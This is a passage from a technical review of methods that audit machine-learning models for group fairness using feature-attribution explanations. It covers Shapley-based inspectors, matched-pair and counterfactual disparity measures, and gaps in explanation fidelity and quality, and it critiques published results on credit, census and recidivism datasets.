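Yang and Howe's result is compatible with the low procedural scores that Wang and colleagues found after training for equal outcomes. Those scores come from comparing similar individuals, and giving extra points to a disadvantaged group can bring the groups' averages together while treating similar people differently.

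### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average attribution for every feature and still get very different explanations. If income adds nothing to anyone's score in group A, but adds 10 points for half of group B and subtracts 10 for the other half, its average attribution is zero in both groups. An auditor can catch this difference by comparing the full distribution of each feature's attributions, but that isn't always enough.

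Mougan and colleagues give an example in which two groups' attributions differ only when we look at both features together. Their model subtracts one coin flip from another, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, where each flip is 0 or 1. People whose flips match belong to group 1 and everyone else to group 0. Within each group, each flip on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the attributions for $x_1$ have the same distribution in both groups, and so do those for $x_2$. Yet everyone in group 1 scores 0, and everyone in group 0 scores 1 or −1.

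They call this a flaw in Lundberg's breakdown, but it is one only under a stricter definition of demographic parity. Lundberg's equation concerns average scores, and both groups average 0.

Their own definition uses the complete list of attributions. A model achieves equal treatment if

$$\phi(X) \perp G,$$

where $\phi(X)$ is a person's list of attributions and $G$ is their group. Knowing someone's attributions would then tell an auditor nothing about their group.

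Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity, because a person's score is the sum of their attributions plus a constant. Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, as in the earlier example where $U$ and $V$ swapped places.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

To test for independence, Mougan and colleagues train a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. They call it the Equal Treatment Inspector. The procedure is:

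1. Split the data into three parts, and train the model under audit on one of them. (If the lender already has a model, skip this step.)
2. Compute Shapley values for the people in another part.
3. Train the inspector to predict each person's group from those Shapley values.
4. Compute Shapley values for the people in the remaining part, apply the inspector to them, and measure how well it separates the groups.
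5. Test whether the separation is better than chance.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the inspector separates the two groups. It is the probability that the inspector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person from group 1 than to a randomly chosen person from the other group, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is a worse measure when the groups have different sizes. If 90% of applicants are white, an inspector that always predicts "white" has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5.

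If attributions are independent of the group, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5, so a measured AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence against equal treatment. The auditor can check for this with a standard test such as the Brunner–Munzel test, which doesn't require the two groups' scores to have distributions of the same shape.

An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which can only add up weighted attributions. On the coin-flip example they use to motivate comparing attributions jointly, every such inspector has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so their usual test would miss a difference that a decision tree could find.

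The published procedure also leaves the protected attribute's attribution out of the inspector's inputs. This is harmless when the model doesn't use the attribute. But if a lender gave everyone in group A five extra points, and the groups were otherwise alike, those points would appear only in the omitted attribution.

Ferrara describes better-than-chance prediction as proof that a model treats groups differently, but a model with one formula for everybody can produce it too.

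The AUC also doesn't measure how large the gaps between groups are in points. Suppose the lender cuts the weight on the neighbourhood default rate from −1.5 to −0.015. The average gap from that feature falls from 6 points to 0.06, which could hardly affect anyone's loan. But a logistic regression can multiply the tiny attributions by 100 and predict people's group as well as before, unless its training penalises large coefficients. Common software applies such a penalty by default, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An auditor who finds a high AUC should therefore also check the average gaps.

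### Results on simulated and census data

Mougan and colleagues first tested the inspector on 10,000 simulated people. Each person had three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and only $X_3$ was related to the group. They varied the strength of that relationship and compared inspectors that used the attributions, the predictions or the raw features.

In the "indirect" case, the correct prediction depends on all three features, so $X_3$ acts as a proxy for the group. The AUC of the attribution-based inspector rose steadily as $X_3$ became more closely related to the group. The inspector that used only predictions was less sensitive because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add variation that obscures the group difference.

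In the uninformative case, the correct prediction depends only on $X_1$ and $X_2$, so $X_3$ doesn't help the model predict. The attribution-based inspector stayed near 0.5, while the one that used raw features raised a false alarm. This result is the best argument for using the method instead of checking whether an applicant's data reveal their race, because attributions leave out group differences that the model doesn't use.

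The researchers then used US census data for California from 2014. They trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on four prediction tasks, and compared pairs of racial groups. Some of the results were:

| Task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
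| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

Assigning people to groups at random in the income data gave an AUC of 0.501, which serves as the null score. Attributions gave a higher AUC than predictions in all 36 comparisons. In 16 of them, the AUC from predictions was below 0.55, the researchers' cut-off for a violation of demographic parity, while the AUC from attributions ranged from 0.557 to 0.753.

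Attributions should do at least as well as predictions, because an inspector can add them up to recover the model's score. Raw features would be a stricter comparison, as in the simulation, but Mougan and colleagues don't report one for the census data. Without it, we can't tell how much the high AUCs reflect the model rather than group differences that any model using these features would pick up. Another of their tests suggests that the features matter a lot, because a logistic-regression inspector had the same AUC of 0.812 for three quite different types of model, and 0.821 for a fourth. Changing the inspector made more difference. When the model was gradient-boosted trees, the AUC was 0.821 with a logistic-regression inspector and 0.634 with a decision-tree inspector.

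To find the sources of unequal treatment, the researchers checked which attributions the inspector relied on by comparing its coefficients with those of inspectors trained on randomly assigned groups. For income, education was the strongest source of difference between racial groups, and hours worked mattered less. In the address task, ancestry was a major source of difference.

The ranking for income is doubtful, though. In a linear example in the same paper, the inspector's coefficient for a feature is inversely proportional to the weight the model gives that feature, so if the lender doubled the weight on income, the inspector's coefficient for income would halve. A large coefficient could therefore mean that the model hardly uses the feature. The appendix gives the coefficients for one pair of groups, White and Other, when both the income model and the inspector are linear. Class of worker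 (such as private employee or self-employed) has the largest coefficient at 0.579, followed by marital status at 0.348. Education's coefficient is −0.007, smaller in size than every other feature's except sex. These coefficients come from a different model and cover only one pair, but they give little support to the idea that education is the main source of the difference.

These comparisons all start with groups the researchers chose in advance. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) instead search for subgroups in which a feature's importance differs greatly from its importance in the population. Across four datasets and four measures of importance, they found such subgroups efficiently even when the number of possible subgroups was very large. Many of the subgroups they found also had potentially serious problems on standard fairness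 metrics. An auditor who searches this widely should confirm each finding on fresh data, because some subgroups will stand out by chance.

### Treating groups as the players

In the methods so far, the "players" that share the credit are features. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, begin with the groups as players and divide a measure of the model's performance between them. With two groups, group A's share is

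$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A, B) + v(A) - v(B)\bigr],$$

where $v$ is the chosen rate, such as the true-positive rate, divided by the rate of a random classifier.

For example, the lender approved 75% of good risks in group A and 87.5% in group B, or 80% overall. Half of all applicants would repay, so the random classifier has a rate of 50%. The values of $v$ are therefore 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.6 for everyone. Group A's share is 0.675 and group B's is 0.925. These shares add up to 1.6 and differ by 0.25, which is the original gap of 12.5 percentage points divided by 50%.

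This will always happen with two groups, because $\varphi_A - \varphi_B = v(A) - v(B)$. The groups therefore have equal shares exactly when they have equal rates. The equivalence between fairness and Shapley values is simple algebra, so the first step gives an auditor no information beyond the rates.

The second step divides each group's share among the features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether a feature contributes equally to both groups' shares. This test is faster than repeatedly resampling the data.

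Looking at each group's contributions separately can also help auditors decide what to do about a gap. Suppose income raises the acceptance rate of both men and women, but men's more. Reducing its role would narrow the gap but lower both groups' rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would raise women's rate. Auditors could not distinguish the two cases using a table that gives only the difference for each feature.

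Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the method to the Adult data, using Shapley values and four related ways of dividing credit. Most of the five indicated that age and weekly hours penalise women, while marital status penalises men. But Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major contributor to the gap favouring men in the same dataset. The papers use different models and remove features differently. Begley and colleagues fill in values from other people, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop the features. Either difference might explain the conflict, but an auditor would get opposite answers about which sex loses from the use of marital status.

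## How do auditors compare explanations for similar people in different groups?

In the loan table, income lowers the average group B applicant's score by 6 points relative to the average group A applicant's. The lender gives everyone half a point per thousand dollars, so the whole difference comes from B's lower incomes. Under Ferrara's equal-treatment criterion, this difference still counts against the lender, because the criterion doesn't match similar applicants. An auditor can examine the formula separately from applicants' circumstances by comparing people whose circumstances are alike. For example, an applicant who earns $54,000 loses 3 points for income whether they are in A or B.

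The auditor first has to decide what must be alike. Four published measures differ on this, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

### Pairing people across groups

The procedural score in Wang and colleagues' experiments has the formal name $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$, short for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. They compute it in five steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group, and find the most similar person in the other group for each of them.
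2. Do the same starting from the other group, which makes 100 pairs in total.
3. Compute Shapley values for both members of every pair.
4. Measure how far apart the two groups' sets of attributions are.
5. Shuffle the group labels many times, and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

The most similar person is the one closest in straight-line distance across all the features, after rescaling each feature to the same spread. Wang and colleagues turn categories into numbers first, so occupation 3 counts as closer to occupation 4 than to occupation 10, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

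For the distance between the two sets, they use the maximum mean discrepancy. It relies on a function $k$ that is 1 for two identical explanations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $e_1$ and $e_1'$ for explanations from the first group, and $e_2$ and $e_2'$ for explanations from the second,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,k(e_1, e_1') + \text{mean}\,k(e_2, e_2') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(e_1, e_2).$$

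If the sets have the same distribution, explanations are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is about zero. Because $k$ compares complete lists of attributions, the measure can detect differences that appear only when several features are considered together.

The final score is a p-value, the share of shuffles counted in step 5. A model passes if its score is above 0.05.

When two independent samples come from one population, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. But for most of the models that Wang and colleagues built to be fair, this p-value was close to 1. This is because of matching. The two members of a close pair have almost identical attributions, so the real sets are more alike than nearly any random split of the same 200 people. A high p-value therefore indicates close matching as well as a fair model.

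Matching also makes the test more likely to miss a disparity. Suppose the model gives a small advantage to the group A member of every pair. Shuffling all the group labels compares this advantage with the ordinary differences between unmatched people, which may be much larger. Swapping labels only within pairs would detect the advantage more easily.

The result also depends on the number of pairs. For unfair models, the score fell towards zero as Wang and colleagues raised the number of pairs from 10 to 500. An auditor who uses only a few pairs may pass a model that would fail a test with more.

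### Results on nine datasets

Wang and colleagues first checked the score on 10,000 simulated people. Each person had two ordinary features, a protected attribute and a proxy that closely tracked it, and all four affected the true result. A network that used only the ordinary features scored 1.000, and one that used all four scored 0.000. The researchers then repeated the test for each feature separately and identified exactly the protected attribute and the proxy in all ten runs.

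The proxy was easy to detect because its values were near 0 in one group and near 1 in the other, so even the most similar people from the two groups differed a good deal on it. If many people from both groups lived in the same neighbourhoods, the auditor could match them on neighbourhood, and the score would not penalise a model for relying on it.

The researchers also built a fair and an unfair network for each of eight real datasets. The fair networks used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute. The table shows each network's procedural score and its gap in positive predictions between groups, where a gap above 0.10 violates demographic parity.

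| Dataset | Score, built to be fair | Outcome gap | Score, built to be unfair | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LSAT (bar exam) | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| German Credit | 0.525 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| KDD (income) | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
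| Bank Marketing | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| Default (credit cards) | 0.993 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Simulated | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The separation between the columns is weaker evidence for the procedural score than it appears. A network counted as unfair only if its Shapley values showed the protected attribute having opposite effects in the two groups. The score compares those same Shapley values, so it was almost certain to flag these networks.

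Three of the nine fair networks had unfair outcomes on at least one metric. The COMPAS network scored 1.000 but exceeded the 0.10 limit on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The network for the Dutch census data exceeded the limit on demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the one for the simulated data exceeded it only on equalized odds, with a gap of 0.119.

There is less evidence of unfair processes producing fair outcomes, since all nine unfair networks violated demographic parity. This was expected for four of them, because the researchers had resampled the data until the records themselves had a gap above 0.10. Two unfair networks passed both of the other outcome tests, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The gaps on these tests were 0.099 and 0.089, respectively, for the Adult network, and 0.063 and 0.093 for the German Credit network. Wang and colleagues'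 follow-up experiment, in which a hand-set weight on the protected attribute nearly equalised outcomes, is a clearer example.

The ordinary COMPAS network is harder to classify. Its score of 0.619 easily passes the 0.05 cut-off but is below the 1.000 scored by the network built to be fair. The ordinary network may treat the races somewhat differently, or its pairs may be less alike, since the researchers had to match people on seven features instead of three.

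Poor matches clearly affected the results on German Credit, a dataset of only 1,000 people. When the researchers drew pairs from a test set of 200, the fair network scored just 0.525, about what two unrelated samples from one population would give. Paired people were 2.77 apart on average. With 15 features that each have a standard deviation of 1, two people picked at random would be about 5.5 apart. Drawing pairs from all 1,000 people reduced the average distance to 2.33 and raised the score to 0.708.

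Wang and colleagues recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 people. For smaller datasets, they suggest generating artificial people to serve as matches. The artificial matches made scores on the German Credit dataset more accurate, but the results then depend on how realistic those matches are.

The score hardly changed when integrated gradients, or a simpler method that multiplies each feature by the model's slope, replaced Shapley values. The replacements took about a quarter of a second on average, compared with 85 seconds for Shapley values. But this test used logistic regression on standardised features. For the weighted sum inside such a model, all three methods give each feature's weight times its distance from the average, so they were bound to agree closely, and the test doesn't show that they would agree on a neural network.

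### Changing only the protected attribute

An auditor can avoid the search for similar people by making an exact copy of each person and changing only the copy's group. In 2025, Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference*, turned this idea into a measure they call EDiff. They compute attributions for the original and the copy, take the absolute difference for each feature, average over people and add up the features:

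$$\text{EDiff} = \sum_j \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j(x_i \mid A=0) - \phi_j(x_i \mid A=1)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute and $n$ is the number of people. The ideal value is 0. To save time, they use FastSHAP, a neural network trained to estimate Shapley values in a single step.

Take the lender with separate formulas, which weights income at 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and debt at −1 and −1.5. The earlier applicant who earned 70 and owed 26 scored 51 under both. Suppose half of all applicants belong to each group, and we explain the lender's whole model, with group as one of the inputs. Switching the applicant from A to B then raises the income attribution from 5.75 to 7.25 and lowers the debt attribution from −6.75 to −8.25. The other attributions stay the same, including that of group. This applicant contributes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 points to EDiff, even though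 the score doesn't change at all. (The earlier figures, in which income added 5 or 8 points, came from explaining each formula by itself.)

With exact Shapley values and a shared reference, EDiff is at least as large as the average change in the score, because the attributions must add up to that change. Therefore, if EDiff is zero, switching people's group changes neither their scores nor their explanations.

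However, the guarantee covers only direct use of the protected attribute. If a lender leaves race out of the model, switching race changes nothing and EDiff is zero, even if the model applies an income rule in A's neighbourhoods and a job-tenure rule in B's.

The copies may also describe people who are unlikely to exist. Popoola and Sheppard (2025) object in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing someone's race but not their postcode can create a combination that rarely or never occurs. Similarly, changing the sex of a husband in the Adult data produces a woman whose recorded role in the household is "husband". The model has almost no training data on such people, so its explanations for them may be arbitrary.

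Germino and colleagues illustrate EDiff with two models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam. One was trained adversarially, which means a second model was trained to predict people's group while the first was trained to prevent it. The other was their own. Both models had nearly equal rates of positive predictions for men and women, with gaps of 0.0003 and 0.0027 respectively. But the adversarial model had an EDiff of 0.43, compared with 0.03 for theirs. These were the worst and best models in one run, so the contrast doesn't show how much models with fair outcomes usually differ.

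It is unclear which sex the adversarial model disadvantages. Germino and colleagues write that its sex feature counts against men, but they warn that a law school using such a model would admit many more men than women with identical grades. Both could be true if other features favour men by more. EDiff can't show which sex is disadvantaged because it discards the signs. An auditor would also need to check whether people's scores rise or fall when their group changes.

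Across nine datasets, the researchers ranked nine training methods by EDiff, where 1 is best. An ordinary network had an average rank of 6.05. Three methods designed to make outcomes fairer did slightly better, with average ranks between 5.10 and 5.47, while two did worse, at 6.96 and 7.45. Training for fairer outcomes therefore had no consistent effect on EDiff.

### Changing the reference input

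Popoola and Sheppard's Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) is the explanation disparity they used to compare 140 trained models. It keeps the person fixed and switches the reference input from one group to the other. For someone with true result $y$, the reference $b_{y,g}$ is the average person in group $g$ who had the same result. The disparity for that person is, up to a constant,

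$$V(x; y) = \left\| \frac{\text{IG}(x; b_{y,0})}{\|\text{IG}(x; b_{y,0})\|} - \frac{\text{IG}(x; b_{y,1})}{\|\text{IG}(x; b_{y,1})\|} \right\|.$$

Each fraction scales a vector of attributions to the same length, so only the proportions between features matter. The measure averages $V$ over people with the same true result, then combines the averages for the two results.

Dana is the applicant from group B who earns 52, owes 14, has been in her job for 8 years and lives where 12% of loans went unpaid. We assume that she would repay, and that the group averages in the loan table also hold among people who would repay. The lender uses its original single formula.

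| Feature | Dana's attribution, measured from A's average | Measured from B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −7 | −1 |
| Debt | +8 | +4 |
| Job years | +8 | +4 |
| Neighbourhood default rate | −9 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | +4 |

After scaling, the two lists are 0.34 apart, even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone. For a linear model, the difference before scaling is simply

$$w_j\,(b_{y,1,j} - b_{y,0,j})$$

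for each feature $j$. Nothing about Dana appears in this expression. It is large when the model gives weight to a feature whose average differs between the groups.

Income can help predict repayment even if people who repay earn less in B than in A, so the formula doesn't establish the claim in Popoola and Sheppard's survey that such weights produce "group-dependent reasoning without legitimate predictive justification." In their work on matched applicants, Popoola and Sheppard themselves call a term of this form spurious, so the meaning of the score depends on an unresolved dispute about reference inputs.

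Comparing scores between implementations is also risky. The text of the GCIG paper divides attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares, while its algorithm divides them by the sum of their absolute values. Under the second method, Dana's two explanations are 0.18 apart instead of 0.34.

### Matching on financial features and the true result

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard propose Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), a measure that compares explanations for pairs of real people. The auditor first chooses a set of financial features, which must reflect ability to repay, be lawful to use and not be strong proxies for group. For each applicant, the auditor finds the person in the other group who is closest on those features and had the same true result. The explanations for both people use the same reference, the average person with the applicant's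 group and true result.

A shared reference keeps differences between group averages from distorting the comparison. In Popoola and Sheppard's example of two matched people, one earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the auditor measured each person from their own group's average, the person with the higher income would seem to get less credit for it, 7 units compared with 10.

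The score is half the distance between the two lists of attributions after scaling each to length 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, this equals

$$\text{CEC} = \sin(\theta/2).$$

Explanations with the same proportions score 0 and exact opposites score 1. An angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5.

Popoola and Sheppard then sort people into four regimes by comparing the members of each pair:

| Regime | Same prediction? | Same reasoning? |
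|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

Popoola and Sheppard are most concerned about Regime B because they think it is the one outcome tests can't detect. But tests that compare whole groups can miss the other regimes too. The earlier lender, which used an income rule for group A and a job-tenure rule for group B, passed such tests while giving some matched applicants opposite decisions. An auditor would have to count the matched pairs with different predictions to notice this, which Popoola and Sheppard do with a separate measure.

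The score also depends on every feature the auditor leaves out of the matching. Suppose we match Dana on income, debt and job years, and her counterpart in group A has the same values but lives in a neighbourhood where only 5% of loans went unpaid. Measured against group B's reference, Dana's attributions are −1, +4, +4 and −3, while her counterpart's are −1, +4, +4 and +7.5. Their score is 0.64, and the difference in neighbourhood accounts for all of it. If we start from the counterpart instead and use group A's reference, the same two people score 0.35.

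An auditor who considers neighbourhood a proxy for race would want to find this difference. But if the missing feature were savings, which a lender may legitimately consider, the result could look the same.

### How often did matched people get different explanations?

Popoola and Sheppard tested an ordinary network and five methods for making outcomes fairer. Three produced unusual results. The first alters the features before training so that they reveal less about a person's group. The second sets separate pass marks for each group after training, and the third trains several models and mixes them. The other two are adversarial training and a penalty on differences in error rates. The table gives the percentage of people in Regime B.

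| Dataset | Ordinary | Altered features | Separate pass marks | Mixed models | Penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 67.9 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Adult | 67.8 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| HMDA 2024 (mortgages) | 50.7 | 52.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| Synthetic | 38.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 40.2 | 39.1 |

The protected attribute was sex in German Credit and Adult, and race in the mortgage records, which US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA).

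These percentages depend on how different two explanations must be to count as different reasoning. Popoola and Sheppard don't state a cut-off, but they say the ordinary network on synthetic data lies close to the boundary between Regimes A and B in their plot. Its average score was 0.293, which suggests a cut-off of about 0.3, or an angle of 35 degrees. They give no reason for drawing the line there, and a higher cut-off would move people out of Regime B.

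On German Credit, the three methods mostly made the predictions agree, which moved people from Regime D to Regime B and raised B's share from 68% to about 90%. This doesn't mean that more people got inconsistent explanations, because about 92% already had explanations that differed from their counterpart's under the ordinary network (68% in B and 24% in D). The methods' average CEC scores were between 0.536 and 0.547, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.559.

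These three methods also did not produce fair outcomes on German Credit. Their EO gaps (here, the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates) were 0.339, 0.182 and 0.212, compared with 0.210 for the ordinary network. On Adult, altering the features and setting separate pass marks raised the gap from 0.124 to 0.297 and 0.351, respectively. The mixed models reduced it to 0.048, with 93.4% of people in Regime B. If the explanations are reliable, that result fits the claim that a model with fair outcomes can give matched people different explanations.

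There is reason to doubt Popoola and Sheppard's results for networks with separate pass marks. Integrated gradients require a model whose output changes smoothly, but separate pass marks turn a network's scores into yes-or-no decisions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Popoola and Sheppard could have explained the underlying network, but the pass marks don't change that network, so its CEC score should be about the same as the ordinary network's. Yet the CEC score on Adult was 0.602 with separate pass marks and 0.478 for the ordinary network, and on synthetic data it was 0.601 and 0.293. Their GCIG results have the same problem, since separate pass marks raised the disparity on Adult from 0.191 to 0.248.

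Popoola and Sheppard don't say how they computed these attributions. They may have trained another network to imitate the final decisions, in which case the explanations would partly describe the imitation. It is also unclear how they computed attributions for the mixed models, since a random mixture of models has no single set of slopes. The figures near 90% are therefore weak evidence about what these methods do to a model's reasoning.

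The results for the ordinary network don't have this problem, but they depend on the matching. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard list seven matching features: loan amount, duration, instalment rate, length of residence, age, number of existing credits and number of dependants. These are all the numeric features in the dataset. The list leaves out the rest, including the applicant's account balance, savings, credit history and length of employment. A woman with a good credit history could therefore be matched with a man with a bad one, and a lender would have good reason to explain their decisions differently.

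On the Adult dataset, the matching features were capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so the paired people are alike mainly in occupation and weekly hours, and can differ widely in age and education.

The mortgage data have a better list of matching features, including income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and property value. The ordinary network had an EO gap of only 0.006, with about half the applicants in Regime B, so it appears to be the best example of equal error rates alongside different explanations. But HMDA records show whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid. Matching on the lender's decision compares people whom past lenders treated alike, and those lenders may have discriminated.

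The network also predicted those decisions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. The public HMDA file includes details such as the interest rate, which lenders generally report only for loans they approved. If the network used such a detail, its explanations would mostly reflect information that lenders don't have when they decide. Popoola and Sheppard don't give a full list of inputs, so this remains a suspicion.

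The paper also reports that training with a penalty for unequal error rates slightly increased the share of people in Regime B on German Credit, from 70.5% to 71.4% (148 to 150 of 210 people). The penalty also failed to make error rates more equal, as the EO gap rose from 0.262 to 0.346.

An auditor could get a more useful null score by matching each person with someone similar in their own group. If two women with similar finances had explanations as far apart as a woman's and a man's, sex would not explain the difference. Popoola and Sheppard don't report this comparison. Even on their synthetic data, where true results depend only on financial features, 39% of people were in Regime B with the ordinary network.

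### What each measure assumes

The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. In Germino and colleagues' experiments, a network trained only to minimise EDiff had the best average rank of nine methods on EDiff but the second-worst on Wang and colleagues' procedural score. The table lists what each measure compares and what must be true for a high disparity, or a low procedural score, to indicate unequal treatment.

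| Measure | What it compares | What it holds fixed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural score ($\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$) | People in one group with the most similar people in the other | All features, as closely as the data allow | Close matches exist, and distance across all features is a sensible measure of similarity |
| EDiff | Each person with a copy in the other group | Every feature except the protected attribute | The model takes the attribute as an input, and its explanations for unrealistic copies are meaningful |
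| GCIG | Two explanations of the same person, measured from each group's average | The person and their true result | A fair model's explanations should not change with the reference group, even if the groups' averages differ |
| CEC | Each person with a similar person in the other group | The chosen financial features (approximately), the true result and the reference | The chosen features cover every legitimate difference, and the recorded results are themselves fair |

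## How do auditors compare the stability and quality of explanations?

When two groups' explanations rest on different features, an auditor still has to decide which features are legitimate. Some measures don't require that decision because they compare only how stable and accurate each group's explanations are. A lender could therefore rely on income for group A and on neighbourhood for group B and still pass, provided that both groups' explanations were equally accurate and stable.

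### Gaps in fidelity

Two studies started this line of work in 2022. One of them, *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), treats an explanation as a simpler model that imitates the original. Its fidelity is how often the two models agree. If the simpler model agrees with the lender's model on 95% of applicants from group A and 85% from group B, the fidelity gap is 10 percentage points.

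Such a gap can also mislead an auditor about outcomes. Suppose the lender's model approves 50% of each group, but the imitation approves 50% of A and 44% of B. An auditor who studied only the imitation would find a 6-point approval gap that the lender's model doesn't have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the imitation misstates the approval gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel out.

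They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two simple models that imitate the whole network at once (a small decision tree and a sum of one curve per feature). For LIME, the average gaps in agreement between groups, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
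| Adult (income) | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law students (bar exam) | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care (death) | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's linear approximations naturally suit a logistic regression better than a network.

Men seem to have received the worse explanations on Adult, where the gap was large. The group with worse explanations was only 6.9 points below the overall average. With two groups, that shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the better-explained group's share of the data, so that group made up about a third of the people, as women do in Adult. Few women in the data earn over $50,000, which probably makes the network's predictions for them easy to imitate.

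SHAP had no gap when it could use every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's output, whether or not they divide it sensibly among the features. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer features.

Balagopalan and colleagues also looked for causes of the gaps. When they kept only ten intensive-care features that barely reveal a patient's sex, the gaps in agreement fell to 0.6 points or less. Training the law-student network for demographic parity reduced the decision tree's gap in agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in fidelity measured by AUC went from 5.8 points to 7.0.

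Researchers simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations to see whether fidelity gaps matter in practice. Larger gaps made the officer's decisions less accurate for one sex than the other. The simulation assumes that explanations influence the officer as they influenced people in an earlier study of a different task, so it illustrates the possible harm but is not evidence of its size.

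### Fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity

The other early study, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), compared groups on four properties:

- **Fidelity.** Add slight noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is right, the prediction should barely move.
- **Stability.** Add slight noise to every feature, and measure how far the attributions move.
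- **Consistency.** Explain the same person several times with different random seeds, and measure how far the attributions move.
- **Sparsity.** Count the features with an attribution above a threshold.

For logistic regression, they also checked whether the explanation's top five features were the five with the largest weights.

The study made 162 comparisons across six explanation methods, three datasets and two kinds of model. Thirty (18.5%) were statistically significant, including 11 of 36 for sparsity, 11 of 36 for the noise test of fidelity, 5 of 36 for stability and 1 of 36 for consistency. Chance alone would produce up to about eight. Each comparison used five random splits of one dataset with overlapping test sets, so the p-values are probably too low.

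Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex, but their evidence is thin. They count 15 significant results from logistic regression and 15 from neural networks. Without the test that only works for logistic regression, the counts are 13 and 15 out of 72 each. The pattern is clearer for the noise test of fidelity, where networks account for 7 of the 11 significant results. For stability, they attribute 80% of the disparities to networks in the text, but their table of p-values shows three out of five.

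The explanation method mattered more. Integrated gradients produced significant disparities in 33% of comparisons, SHAP in 30%, and MAPLE in only 4%, although all three explained the same models.

### Removing the most important feature

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, argued that gaps in explanation quality are evidence of bias in the model itself. They preferred quality to content because a program can score quality in any field, while judging content takes expert knowledge of each one.

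Their quality score for person $i$ depends on what happens when the auditor blanks out the feature that the explanation ranks highest:

$$Q_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct before}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct after}].$$

The score is 1 if removing the feature turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, which suggests that the feature really was important. They call the top $K$ percent of explanations "high quality" and compute two gaps:

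$$\Delta_{\text{REF}} = \bigl|P(\text{high quality} \mid G=0) - P(\text{high quality} \mid G=1)\bigr|,$$

$$\Delta_{\text{VEF}} = \bigl|\bar{Q}_0^K - \bar{Q}_1^K\bigr|.$$

The ratio-based gap, $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$, compares the share of each group that has high-quality explanations. The value-based gap, $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$, compares the average quality of those explanations, because groups with equal shares can still differ in how good their high-quality explanations are.

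Explanations tend to rate higher on this measure when the decision is close. Dana, who scores 52 when the pass mark is 50, gains 6 points from her low debt. If we set her debt to the average, she falls to 46 and the lender refuses her. Assuming that she would repay, her explanation has a quality of 1. If she earned $120,000 instead, she would score 86, and income would be her top feature. Setting her income to the average would leave her at 56, still approved, so her explanation would have a quality of 0. Both explanations are exactly right about the formula, but a group with more borderline applicants would seem to get better explanations.

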